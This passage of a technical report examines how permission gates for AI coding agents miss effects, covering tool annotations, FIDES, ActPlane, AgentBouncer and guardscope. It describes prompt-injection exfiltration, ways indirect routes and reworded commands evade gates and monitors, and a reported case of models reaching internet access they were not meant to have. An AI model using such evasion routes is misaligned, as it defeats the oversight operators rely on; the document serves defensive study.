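The specification's page on tools includes an example called execute_sql, which takes a region and the text of a database query. That query could list yesterday's orders or delete them, but the tool has a single definition, so its hints have to cover both. Shell tools and general-purpose HTTP tools have the same problem. The only accurate label for all of these tools is mutating, which makes the gate check every harmless call as well. The release assistant's run_tests should also be labeled mutating, regardless of how the team's table labels it, because it runs whatever code the project's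 tests contain.

A read can also send data out. When the assistant calls fetch_url, it sends the address to someone else's server. Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, explains in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* that an ordinary page request to an approved host can carry data in its query string, the part of the address after the question mark. A search tool likewise sends the user's search terms to whoever runs the search engine. Both tools may leave the remote system unchanged, so the read-only label can be accurate, but the label does not cover data crossing the team's boundary, which the team also wants to know about.

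Of the four annotations, openWorldHint comes closest, but gates can easily ignore it when deciding whether to ask. In the version that Yao and colleagues examined, Codex runs a tool without asking if the server marks it read-only and not destructive, even when the tool reaches the open web. That rule would let through tools marked read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, the most common combination of hints in Trofimov and Novikov's census. The combination covered 39.9% of tools, but nearly all of those came from the one large publisher, and the share was 7.3% without it.

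A third label for tools that send data out would help, but it would not determine how risky a given call is. A search request is harmless if the agent has read only public documentation in that session, but if it has opened the customer database and an email from a stranger, the same request could send customer records out on the stranger's instructions. Once an agent has read untrusted content, Thakker would require approval before it sends data out or takes any other consequential action. A gate can apply this rule if it keeps a record of the session, as the monitors do in the formal study of prompt-injection defences. Network limits can also contain the risk.

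Reads can also harm the system that serves them. RFC 9110, the 2022 standard for the protocol browsers use to request pages (HTTP), calls the methods GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE "safe", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. The server may still change something. The standard gives two examples: a server that logs every request until its disk fills up and it fails, and a click on an advertisement that charges the advertiser. Both requests count as safe because the client did not ask for the side effect.

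This definition settles who is responsible, but a gate's owner usually cares about what happens. If the assistant looks up ten thousand addresses in a service that charges for each lookup, the company has to pay, however harmless each request was. Similarly, a database query can lock the rows it reads, so that other programs must wait to change them. An operator who asks only whether the tool writes data will miss both effects. For costs that build up over many calls, a spending or rate limit is probably more useful than approval of each call, since no single lookup looks wrong.

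### The Google Web Accelerator episode

In May 2005, Google released the Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked them. This was reasonable if every link was safe to follow, as it should have been under the HTTP standard of the time. But some web applications used ordinary links as delete buttons, so fetching the page deleted the item.

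The software company 37signals traced its customers' missing pages to the accelerator and warned other developers. Search engines had followed links for years without doing this kind of damage, largely because the delete links were on pages that required a login. The accelerator ran in the user's own browser, where the user was already logged in. It also bypassed the "are you sure?" boxes that some sites displayed, because those boxes were scripts triggered by a click and the accelerator followed links without clicking them.

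RFC 9110 makes the site's owner responsible in such cases. If an address performs an unsafe action, the owner must disable that action for safe methods. People still lost their pages, however. Like the accelerator, the release assistant's fetch_url followed the convention, but the build server did not, so opening a page started a build. A gate that treats every GET as read-only is correct only if the owner of every site the agent can reach has followed the rule. The agent is also often logged in as a user, so it can reach the pages where a mistake matters most.

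### Labels that go out of date

A correct label can become wrong after the team assigns it. Suppose the supplier of search_docs adds a feature that saves each search to a page that other customers can see. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, and the team's table still lists the tool as read-only.

MCP partly addresses the problem of tools changing after review. Under the current specification, a server's list of tools may change, and a server that has declared support for change notices should send one, but only to clients that have subscribed. A harness can also keep a copy of each tool's definition and request a new review when the definition changes. Neither method detects a change in a tool's behavior if its definition stays the same. The team can pin the version of a tool that runs locally and review each upgrade, but for a hosted tool it has to rely on the supplier.

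People also disagree about what the labels mean. Yao and colleagues had two language models from different companies read the code of 366 tools and decide which were destructive. The models agreed on 89% of them, with a kappa of 0.70 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed more often on how each tool asked for confirmation, a more mechanical question (95%, with a kappa of 0.93). Two human annotators later reviewed a sample of 60 tools and agreed with the models' destructiveness labels for 51 of the 56 they were sure about. In the other five cases, the models had labeled an action destructive, but the annotators judged it reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. A team will get more consistent labels if it writes down whether renaming counts as destructive instead of leaving the decision to each developer.

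### Why no program can label every tool correctly

No program that reads a tool's code can report correctly in every case whether the tool will ever write anything. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack.

A short argument shows why this applies to writing. Suppose a classifier could examine any program and always answer correctly whether running it will delete a file. Take any program P and build a new program Q that does two things:

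1. Run P, with its access to files switched off.
2. Delete a file.

Q deletes a file if and only if P finishes, because otherwise Q never reaches its second step. We could therefore use the classifier's answer about Q to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the classifier cannot exist.

This rules out a perfect classifier, but a useful one remains possible if it makes errors in only one direction. A conservative classifier calls a tool read-only only when it can establish that the tool has no way to write. It might check, for example, that neither the tool's code nor anything the code calls contains an operation for changing files, using the network or starting another program. It labels everything else mutating. Let W be the set of programs that write and F the set that the classifier flags. A conservative classifier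 guarantees

W ⊆ F

so it misses nothing, provided that its list of writing operations is complete. In return, it raises false alarms, which are the programs in F but not in W. A tool that contains a delete function but never uses it is one of them.

By Rice's theorem, no analyser can classify every possible tool correctly, so one that never misses a write must raise false alarms. It must raise them on infinitely many possible tools, because a programmer could list a finite number as exceptions and get a perfect classifier. The team can still clear the false alarms among its own eight tools by hand, which may be all it needs. But it can't expect a vendor to ship an analyser that works on any tool and never misses a write or raises a false alarm. The team also can't analyse hosted tools, because it doesn't have their code.

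### Labelling the tool, the call or the consequence

Labeling a tool takes little effort, and people can review the label before the agent runs. Labels work well for narrow tools such as send_email, where every call does roughly the same thing. For broad tools such as a shell or execute_sql, the gate has to check the arguments.

AWS's policy rules can test a call's arguments before the call runs. For coding agents, Thakker suggests a list of approved commands that can run without asking, including the project's build and test tools and commands that only read from version control. The agent would have to ask before running anything else. He prefers this to a list of forbidden commands because a coding agent "will always find the command you didn't think to forbid". Anthropic's example hook for rm commands uses the forbidden-command approach.

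Rice's theorem still applies when each call is labelled, because a shell command can start any program and a SELECT query can call a function that writes data. A cautious rule for execute_sql would therefore let through only queries made up of operations the team has already reviewed.

Taneja and Weber propose labelling by resource and consequence. Their system assigns each command to one of 33 classes, according to what the command would do. The classes include reading credentials, running code fetched from the network and deploying software. Writes to files fall into several classes, depending on whether the path suggests documentation, tests, business logic or dependencies. If c is a command and π_k is the test for class k, the label is

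ρ(c) = the most severe class k for which π_k(c) is true, or shell_exec if none is

The shell_exec class covers generic shell execution. The system keeps a separate record for each pair of resource and class. An agent can earn the right to edit documentation in one repository without supervision, while reading a credential file always requires a decision. For 13 of the 33 classes, an agent can never earn the right to act unsupervised.

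| What carries the label | Example for the release assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | write_file is mutating | treats a typo fix like a change to the deployment settings |
| The call | a database query that only reads can run | needs a parser for each kind of argument |
| The resource and consequence | edits to the documentation can run, edits to the deployment settings need approval | needs many classes and someone to maintain them |

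Some of the measurements are encouraging. Taneja and Weber gave a live agent 53 skills, which are packages of written instructions for agents, from a public registry. The registry's scanners had cleared all 53, but each skill documented an action from one of the thirteen permanently restricted classes. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of the skills, and the gate blocked or held all 23. However, the count of attempts seems to come from the gate's own classifier, so a dangerous command that it mistook for an ordinary one would not be counted. In a separate check of 50 held commands, the classifier had assigned the right class to 49.

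In another experiment, only two of the agent's 144 commands appeared word for word in the documentation, and 50 belonged to a class that the documentation never showed. All 50 were generic shell commands, so they were not more dangerous than the documented steps. But a reviewer who assigns labels by reading a skill's instructions would not have foreseen about a third of the commands.

The classifier did worse when the wording of commands changed. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in eight ways that preserved the effect, and counted a case as a success if the classifier rated the new version at least as severe as the original. It recognised every version that wrapped the command inside another or placed it in a longer chain, but none that spread the action over several steps. The success rate averaged 52% across the eight kinds of rewriting. Counting each of the 59 cases equally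 gives 75%, but most of the cases were of the easy kinds, so the lower figure is fairer. A function that reads one command at a time cannot detect a consequence that arises only from a sequence, even with better patterns for single commands.

Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which sells the system, and they tested no competing product. Outsiders can rerun the classifier but cannot read its rules. To their credit, they publish the rewriting test and describe nine defects they found in their own system and measurement code. One defect let commands that matched no class go through unclassified.

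### Whether to treat unknown calls as mutating

A gate needs a rule for calls it can't classify. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, it would treat them as mutating. MCP's default values do this, as does Taneja and Weber's generic class. GitLab's default for a tool without a rule appears to do the reverse.

Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with 25 applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs (weighted to represent the registry), the call would run by default with no enforced human approval. They estimated that this share would fall to 5.4% under the cautious rule, if every application asked for approval before running any tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive.

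A strict rule would also ask users about more harmless tools. Among tools that the researchers' automatic filter wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of tool-application pairs in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These figures count each pair once, so a tool that an agent calls a hundred times a day counts the same as one it never calls. They also leave out plain reads that the filter never flagged. If more than half of local tools carry no annotations, as in Afsar's sample, a strict rule would ask about many of those reads too, which would again overwork the release manager.

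Most of the interruptions in Taneja and Weber's experiment also came from the unknown category. The gate stopped the agent 170 times, or 3.2 times per skill, and 145 of these stops were for generic shell commands. An operator who let those commands run would see only 0.5 stops per skill, but would also let through any dangerous command the classifier failed to recognise.

A track record can reduce the questions more safely, though it takes longer than people tend to assume. Suppose that an agent's actions of one kind go wrong independently at a rate ε. The chance of seeing N clean runs in a row is (1 − ε)^N, so to rule out a rate of ε or more with 95% confidence, the operator needs

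N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

Ruling out a failure rate of 5% takes 59 clean runs in a row. Because each rejection resets the count, an agent that does fail 5% of the time would need about 392 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row. Ten clean runs, the default in Taneja and Weber's own product, cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. They also point out a problem that a larger N doesn't fix. Only runs that a person approved count, and that person, who may have been catching the bad ones, stops reviewing runs once the agent passes the threshold.

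For the release assistant, it makes sense to treat unknown calls as mutating but send them to an automatic check first, and to a person only if that check cannot clear them. The team should also keep the unknown list short by labelling each tool when it enters the registry. Labelling eight tools takes an afternoon, but it would take longer for a server like the largest in Afsar's sample, which offered 300. For a server that size, the team may prefer to expose only the tools the assistant needs.

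The cautious default does not help with the remaining 5.4% of pairs. In these, the server labels a destructive tool read-only or non-destructive, so the gate never treats it as unknown. When Yao and colleagues added the destructive tools that their filter had missed, the share rose to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. Asking about every tool not marked read-only would catch those wrongly marked non-destructive, but it would add still more questions. For a tool wrongly marked read-only, the team has to check the call itself rather than trust the server's label.

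## Effects that permitted calls cause indirectly

Suppose the release assistant's team has put update_ticket behind the gate, relabelled run_tests as mutating, and set the gate to check every call, including reads. The last two factors in the coverage formula are then 1, so coverage equals P(R), the share of effects that are visible in a call's tool name and arguments. P(R) stays below 1 because programs do more than their invocations show, files and settings take effect later, and other services act with their own authority. Harmless calls can also add up to a harmful result, even when the gate checks each one.

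### Programs that do more than their invocation shows

A call to run_tests contains only the tool's name and a project folder. One of the tests first empties a shared folder called archive on the build machine, which deletes files that a colleague still needs. Checking the call gives the gate no reason to refuse it, since the project folder is correct and the assistant runs the tests many times a day.

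Shell commands have the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which describes an access scheme for coding agents, an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install packages, all with the user's privileges. Reading the command's text helps when the text shows the effect, as with `rm`, but a command that starts the project's build script gives only the script's name. The gate could read the script too, but by Rice's theorem it could not always predict what the script will do.

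The program may not receive the same command that the gate checked. Between the harness and the program, a command can pass through wrappers and shells that interpret spaces and quotation marks differently. If one of them drops the quotation marks around a folder called "release notes", the program may look for two folders, "release" and "notes". *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) points out that defences against planted instructions and security analyses of MCP address whether a call may run, not whether the program received the call the agent sent.

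The evaluation of *AgentBouncer* indicates how much a gate can miss this way. The evaluation combined 85 harmful goals with ordinary bug-fixing tasks and delivered each goal by four routes: text in the task description, a tool that does more than its description says, a script already on the machine, and code that runs along with the project's tests. Automatic checks then looked for the effect itself, such as a changed file or a request arriving at a test server. Without a defence, 99.4% of the 340 attacks succeeded.

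Drift, a defence that uses a language model to compare each tool call with a plan, did fairly well against instructions in the task description, where 34% of attacks succeeded, but every attack by the other three routes succeeded. Another defence, which classifies each tool call as safe or unsafe, limited attack success to 11.5% overall, but only by refusing most calls. Without any attack, its refusals made 72% of harmless calls fail, and the agent solved 1% of its tasks instead of 71%. *AgentBouncer*, which checks programs' requests to the operating system, let 10.6% of attacks succeed and left the agent about as useful as before. Its developers also designed the test, so it probably suits their system, but that doesn't explain why Drift stopped no attacks on three of the four routes.

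*AgentBouncer* was less reliable on writes that take effect only later. The input to the language model that makes its decisions showed that a program was trying to write to a shell's start-up file, but not what it was trying to write. Five of the 20 attacks of that type succeeded.

### Files and settings that take effect later

The team asks the assistant to make the test results easier to read. The assistant calls write_file to add a reporting plug-in to the test configuration, and the release manager approves the one-line change. From then on, every call to run_tests also uploads a report, with file names and error messages, to the plug-in maker's website. The upload isn't visible in the write_file call, which showed only the added line, or in the run_tests calls, which look the same as before.

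In this example, the assistant changed one of its own tools through an edit that the gate checked and a person approved. A review of run_tests that morning would have been out of date by the afternoon, even though no supplier had released a new version.

Someone else's program may also act on the file. A colleague who downloads the project and runs its tests on her laptop will upload a report too, and the scheduled job that notified four thousand customers ran at night, with no agent involved. In both cases, no tool call occurs at the time of the effect. The gate's log contains the edit, but nothing links it to the effect hours later on another machine.

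The risk depends on whether another program treats the file as instructions. A program will carry out what is written in a build script, a test configuration or a job schedule, so an error there can do more harm than a typing error in the documentation. Many coding agents also automatically load a file called AGENTS.md when they start work on a project, so text that the assistant writes there can later direct another agent. A team that knows which files work this way can block or review writes to them, but there are usually more of these files than people expect.

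### Services that act with their own authority

The assistant comments on a ticket and marks it as resolved. The gate allows the call to update_ticket because editing tickets is routine. The issue tracker then emails the comment to everyone who follows the ticket, including sixty people at other companies. The team requires approval for mail to outsiders, but that rule applies to send_email, which the assistant never called. The tracker sent the mail using its own permission.

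Security engineers call a program in the tracker's position a confused deputy. Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it permission to write files there so that it could record statistics about its use. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

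The company's billing records were in SYSX. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy found no single faulty line of code. The compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, but became wrong when the company later gave the compiler permission to write in SYSX. A check for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, and a check for the directory's name would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file.

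Tymshare first let programs choose between their two authorities, but this complicated the system, and some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass.

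In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they describe as the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks in a programming-language setting. They also related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted results.

A tool-call gate checks whether the assistant is allowed to call a service, but the effect of the call depends on what the service itself can do. The assistant may therefore be able to cause effects it has no permission to cause directly, for example through a build server that has the password to the production system or a database that runs stored procedures with its owner's rights. OpenAI (2026) reported that during an internal test in July 2026, a service its models had permission to use gave them internet access they were not supposed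 to have.

### Harmless calls that add up, and how FIDES tracks them

A customer asks on a public ticket when the next version will come out. To answer, the assistant reads the release plan, which also describes a security flaw that the team has not announced. It then posts a comment that gives the date and describes the flaw as a reason to upgrade. The gate allows the assistant to read the plan and to comment on tickets. It can inspect the whole comment in the arguments to update_ticket, but it has no information showing that one sentence came from a confidential file.

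Information-flow control supplies that knowledge by labeling data and carrying the labels along as programs use it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea to Denning's 1976 work and names FIDES and CaMeL as two systems that apply it to AI agents. Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed FIDES at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

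In FIDES, each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people who could read every part may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chen may read the release plan, and Ben, Chen and Dana may read the budget, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of both. A tool's result gets the label

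ℓ(result) = ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(data the tool may read)

where ⊔ is this way of combining labels. Before each call, FIDES can apply two rules:

- A consequential call may run only if neither the decision to make it nor its arguments depend on untrusted data.
- A call may send data to a group of people R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people allowed to read the data.

Anyone can read a public ticket, but only the team may read the release plan, so FIDES would block the comment under the confidentiality rule.

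Labels spread quickly, however, because nobody can tell reliably which part of its context a language model relied on for an answer. FIDES therefore gives the answer the combined label of everything in the model's context. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, all its later decisions count as untrusted. To limit this, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables outside the main model's context. The model can pass these variables to other tools without reading their contents. If the assistant needs information from them, a separate model without tools can read the contents and return an answer in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer, for example, leaves almost no room for a planted instruction.

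Costa and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. By their own count, which leaves out cases the benchmark misjudged, a basic agent without checks carried out 152 of the planted tasks. With the label checks switched on, no planted task succeeded, even against the basic agent. The checks alone therefore provided the protection, and the main benefit of hiding data in variables was to let the agent finish more of its real work:

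| Tasks completed without an attack | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

These are old models. The gap narrowed with a better one, OpenAI's o1, which raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%. The perfect security score deserves more caution, because the researchers labelled a data field untrusted whenever at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels covered every attack. An operator has no list of the attacks in advance and has to guess which fields a stranger could write to.

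FIDES also tracks only explicit flows, in which the data itself moves. Suppose the assistant opens a public ticket only when confidential sales figures are poor. The ticket then reveals that the figures are poor without containing any of them. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because preventing such leaks would effectively mean banning public actions once the agent might have read a secret.

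The most important limit for coverage is that the FIDES formula requires a declaration of what data a tool may read. FIDES also needs a declaration of what the tool may write, so that it can label the data the tool leaves behind. The team can quickly list both for a tool that posts a comment, but run_tests may read or write anything on the machine that the test code can reach. If the team declares all of that, one untrusted input taints everything, but if it declares only what the tests normally touch, the declaration will be wrong about the archive folder. FIDES tracks data going into and out of a tool, but it does not track what happens while a program runs.

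Microsoft now ships FIDES as an experimental, Python-only part of its Agent Framework. In the documentation's example, an agent that sorts reports on GitHub may read a private file, but the framework then blocks it from posting a public comment or asks a person first. The framework marks unlabelled tool results as untrusted, which the documentation describes as failing closed, but it also marks them as public. If a developer forgets to label a tool that returns customer records, the framework will stop those records from triggering a sensitive action, but the confidentiality rule will not stop the agent from publishing them.

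### Following effects into subprocesses: ActPlane

The operating system's kernel is better placed to monitor what a running program does, because the program must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. ActPlane, a policy engine from June 2026, moves information-flow control into the kernel. Its developers first studied the written rules for coding agents in 64 software repositories, such as "run tests before committing", and found 607 that an operating system could enforce. ActPlane targets rules about single events or sequences of events, which made up 45% of all the rules studied. Many of the others concern what the agent writes, and the kernel cannot check whether code is well written.

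An ActPlane rule names a source, an operation to watch for, and an effect: notify the agent, block the operation, or kill the process. A rule can also require earlier events. For example, one rule from the study allows a commit only if the tests have run successfully since the source code last changed. Each rule includes a plain-language reason, which ActPlane passes to the agent when the rule applies.

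To apply rules beyond the first program, ActPlane gives every process, file and network address a set of labels. In simplified form, if L(x) is the set of labels on x, the kernel updates the sets as follows:

- when process p starts process q, q receives the labels in L(p)
- when p reads file f, L(p) becomes L(p) ∪ L(f)
- when p writes f, L(f) becomes L(f) ∪ L(p)

Suppose the team labels the release assistant's process AGENT and writes a rule that blocks any process with this label from deleting files in the archive folder. The assistant calls run_tests, the harness starts the test program, and the test program starts a clean-up script. Each process inherits the label from the process that started it. When the script tries to delete the first file, the kernel blocks the deletion because the script has the AGENT label, even though the tool call mentioned neither the script nor the folder.

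Labels on files help with delayed effects too. If the assistant writes a script and a different program on the same machine runs it later in the session, the label passes from the assistant to the file and then to the program. The label is not carried over if the file is moved to a colleague's laptop. By default, labels never go away, so in a long session they can spread until ActPlane restricts far more than the team intended.

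ActPlane can refuse an operation in advance only if the machine's kernel also has BPF-LSM active, and its code documentation includes a function that tests for this. The kill effect ends the process only after the operation. In the *AgentBouncer* evaluation, a different monitor that killed processes after the event acted too late to prevent 24 attacks from taking full effect and 37 more from taking partial effect.

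### The comparison with tool-level checks

ActPlane's evaluation used 38 of the 607 rules, from 15 repositories. For each rule, a coding agent running GPT-5.5, which could not see the systems under test, wrote five traces. A trace is a record of realistic coding work, with prompts, file edits and commands. Two of the five comply with the rule, and one of these resembles a violation. The other three violate it. A direct trace makes the forbidden change in a tool call. In a script trace, the agent writes a script and then runs it, so the change happens in a subprocess. A hidden trace places the change in a supporting file behind a command that looks ordinary. Of the 190 traces, 76 comply with their rule and 114 violate it.

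Five systems then handled each trace. Three of them work at the tool level. The prompt filter is a language model that decides whether to allow each call, the pattern matcher compares calls with fixed text patterns, as many hooks do, and the third is FIDES. The developers also ran ActPlane in full and in a version that enforces the same rules but doesn't explain its refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 translated each rule into the required form for every system except the prompt filter. After the replay, the tested agent could take up to five more steps.

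| System | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | False positives (of 76) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matcher | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

The compliance score is the share of all 190 traces with a correct outcome. For a violation, the outcome is correct only if the system reacts and the agent learns of the problem and starts to correct it. ActPlane reacted to 77.2% of the violations, against 34% to 40% for the three tool-level systems. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-level ones fell to near zero on hidden traces, where the forbidden change happened inside a program they could not inspect.

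Without the explanations, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent corrected itself after only 31.4% of detections, compared with 97.7% when it received explanations. An agent that receives only a permission error has little information about what it did wrong, and may look for another way to do the same thing.

A system that never intervened would get all 76 compliant traces right and score 40%, so the tool-level systems were only a little better than no enforcement. This is partly because the developers built the benchmark to test indirect paths, and two of its three kinds of violation are indirect. If direct, script and hidden traces are equally common, a gate that caught every direct violation and no others would detect one violation in three, which is close to the tool-level systems' result. The benchmark is good evidence that such gates miss indirect effects, but it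 doesn't measure how often those effects occur in ordinary work. An operator whose agent rarely runs scripts would see a much smaller gap.

The systems differed in what they record as well as in where they run the check. Eighteen of the 38 rules depend on the order of events, and ActPlane records earlier events while the prompt filter and pattern matcher don't. A tool-call gate with a session record might close part of the gap on those rules. FIDES records trust and secrecy but has no natural way to express that tests must come before a commit, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it does the job it was designed for.

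A language model judged the outcomes, and it was told whether each trace was supposed to be a violation. The developers reviewed the cases it flagged as doubtful and 50 random ones, and agreed with it every time. They also repeated the experiment with a different model as agent, filter and judge, and ActPlane scored 77.4%. These checks make gross errors of judgement unlikely, but the scoring rules still affect the results. The judge had to count any warning on a compliant trace as a false positive. That probably explains why ActPlane had 18 false positives with explanations and 1 without, although both versions use the same engine. The version without explanations doesn't deliver notifications, so they couldn't count as false positives, but it also had little chance of credit on rules that only notify.

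Seventeen of the 18 real false positives came from translation, because Claude had written the rules too broadly. The 18 amount to nearly a quarter of the compliant traces, which is a lot of interruptions for a team. The developers also let the translator revise its rules once after seeing the violations that ActPlane had missed, and detection rose to 94.7%. Since they measured this on the same traces, we can conclude that the rule language can express the missed cases, but not that a team would write them correctly before an incident.

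### Cost, and the cases ActPlane missed

With 32 rules active, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent session and 6.5% to a build of the Linux kernel, a much heavier load on the system. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%, and opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58. That delay is negligible for an agent that waits several seconds for each reply from its model. The rules never fired in these tests, so the figures exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

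ActPlane was also tested on 21 coding tasks from the OctoBench benchmark, chosen because the kernel could enforce part of what the user had asked for. Compared with no enforcement, the score for following the user's request rose by 9.9 points, while the score for items explicitly about compliance rose by only 2.8. A second agent wrote the rules for these tasks and adjusted them 110 times during the work, so some of the gain may come from its guidance rather than enforcement.

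A larger test used all 361 tasks in OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office and personal-assistant tasks that include unsafe requests, such as copying out passwords or altering financial records. A language model read each task description and wrote rules before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

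In this benchmark the unsafe act is part of the request, so a model that reads the request can often work out what to forbid. The release assistant's indirect effects are harder to anticipate. Nobody asked it to empty the archive folder, and a rule-writer who read "run the tests" would have had no reason to mention that folder.

The 28 missed cases fall into three groups. In some, the harm was in a chat message, which gives the kernel nothing to block. In others, it was in the content of a file, but ActPlane mainly controls where a program writes. In the rest, the agent uploaded a file to a service or changed a database inside one. The rule-writer had identified the right target, but the agent reached it by a path that ActPlane's hooks do not observe. A correct rule therefore does not guarantee that an action will be checked, and the hooks should be tested separately, for example through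 the comparison with kernel records in *guardscope* (2026).

Checks in the kernel generally have difficulty with network services. *AgentBouncer* explains that a web request appears to the kernel only as a connection to a numerical address, usually with encrypted contents, so fetching a package and sending out a secret can look the same. Its system routes all traffic through a proxy that decrypts and reads each request. For the release assistant, such a proxy could read the comment on its way to the issue tracker, but not the tracker's emails to sixty outsiders, because the tracker sends those from its own machines.

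## Measuring how much of an agent's activity a gate checks

To find gaps like the ones in ActPlane's hooks, a team needs to compare its gate's decisions with a separate record of the agent's effects. It can't find them by reading its rules or the gate's log.

### Why the gate's own log is not enough

Suppose the release assistant's gate logs 120 decisions in a month. The assistant may have caused 120 effects, all of them checked, or 200 effects, 80 of which bypassed the gate. The log looks the same in both cases, so the team can't work out the coverage from it.

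A log entry doesn't prove that a check ran, either. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Every file edit in their data was recorded as "allowed", but the debug log showed no classifier run for any of them. Auto mode exempts edits inside the project folder by design. An auditor who took "allowed" to mean that the classifier had checked the edit would have overstated the coverage.

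The record of effects should come from something that neither the agent nor the gate controls, such as the mail server's list of sent messages. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) built such a record for the 410 main runs of a coding agent. In each run they planted a new made-up secret, saved everything that reached two local web servers, and compared the project's files before and after. In some configurations a sandbox cut the agent off from the network, and a separate program on the host sent approved requests for it. One version of that program checked each request's destination but not its contents, so it delivered secrets to an approved address while the sandbox worked as intended. Singh and Srinivasa point out that a log of decisions can record a block even when the record of effects shows a delivery.

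Effect records have gaps too. In a supporting study of 72 runs, Singh and Srinivasa's detector missed three disclosures, which the researchers later recovered by decoding the data. For the release assistant, a record from the build machine would include the files that the tests delete, but not the emails that the issue tracker sends. Effects missing from the record have probably also escaped the gate, so an incomplete record tends to make coverage look better than it is.

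### How guardscope measures coverage

*guardscope*, a measurement framework from November 2026, uses the operating-system kernel as its independent record. It works in two stages. First, an analysis of a control's source code predicts which kinds of action the control can check. Each prediction is checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain, and cites the files that support it. The framework then sets up a working deployment, makes an agent harness carry out 15 fixed actions, and determines what happened to each one. The main outcomes are:

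- Checked: the action crossed a point where the control evaluated it, whether the control allowed or denied it.
- Bypassed: the action took effect without crossing such a point.
- Prevented: something outside the control's policy, such as a network filter, blocked the action.

An action counts as indeterminate if the records aren't enough to classify it. Counting prevented actions separately from checked ones is useful because a filter can stop an action that the gate never checked. If someone later removes the filter, the action will bypass the gate.

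Before each run, the framework attempts an action that the loaded policy must deny. The run begins only if the control refuses the action and a record of the refusal arrives. Without this test, a control that was still starting up would seem to have gaps in its coverage. Operators could run the same test on a live gate, and it would probably have exposed the Cursor hook whose malformed reply let a command through.

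During the run, a monitoring program called Tracee records events in the kernel. The framework matches the control's decisions to these events using identifiers attached to the tool calls. An action that never reaches the control leaves no decision to match, so the framework identifies the action by its target, which the framework set in advance. The framework accepts a control's report that it denied an action only if the kernel record contains no trace of the action taking effect. Without Tracee, the framework still runs but labels its results self-reported and unverified.

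### Which paths each placement can check

The developers of *guardscope* list 15 paths from an agent's decision to its effect, and eight placements for a control. The first placement is no control at all. The next three use a gateway, a checkpoint on the traffic between the harness and its tool servers:

- a gateway for tool servers that the harness reaches over HTTP
- the same gateway with a filter that blocks direct network connections
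- a gateway with that filter that also handles the local tool servers

Three more placements are inside the harness: its own permission system, that system combined with an HTTP gateway, and a policy engine in the harness's process. The last is in the kernel. The table shows what the developers derived for each path, with a single column for the three placements inside the harness because their results are identical.

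| Path from decision to effect | HTTP gateway | Gateway with filter | Gateway with filter, all tool servers | Inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A function changes only the harness's memory | no | no | no | yes | no |
| A tool in the harness uses files or the network directly | no | no | no | no | yes |
| The harness starts a program and waits for it | no | no | no | yes | yes |
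| Direct network connection | no | prevented | prevented | no | yes |
| Request to a local helper program | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Call to a tool server that the harness runs as a child program | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Call to a tool server over another local channel | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A tool that itself calls a tool server | depends | depends | depends | no | yes |
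| Work handed to another agent | depends | depends | depends | depends | yes |
| Job handed to a scheduler or system service | no | no | no | no | depends |
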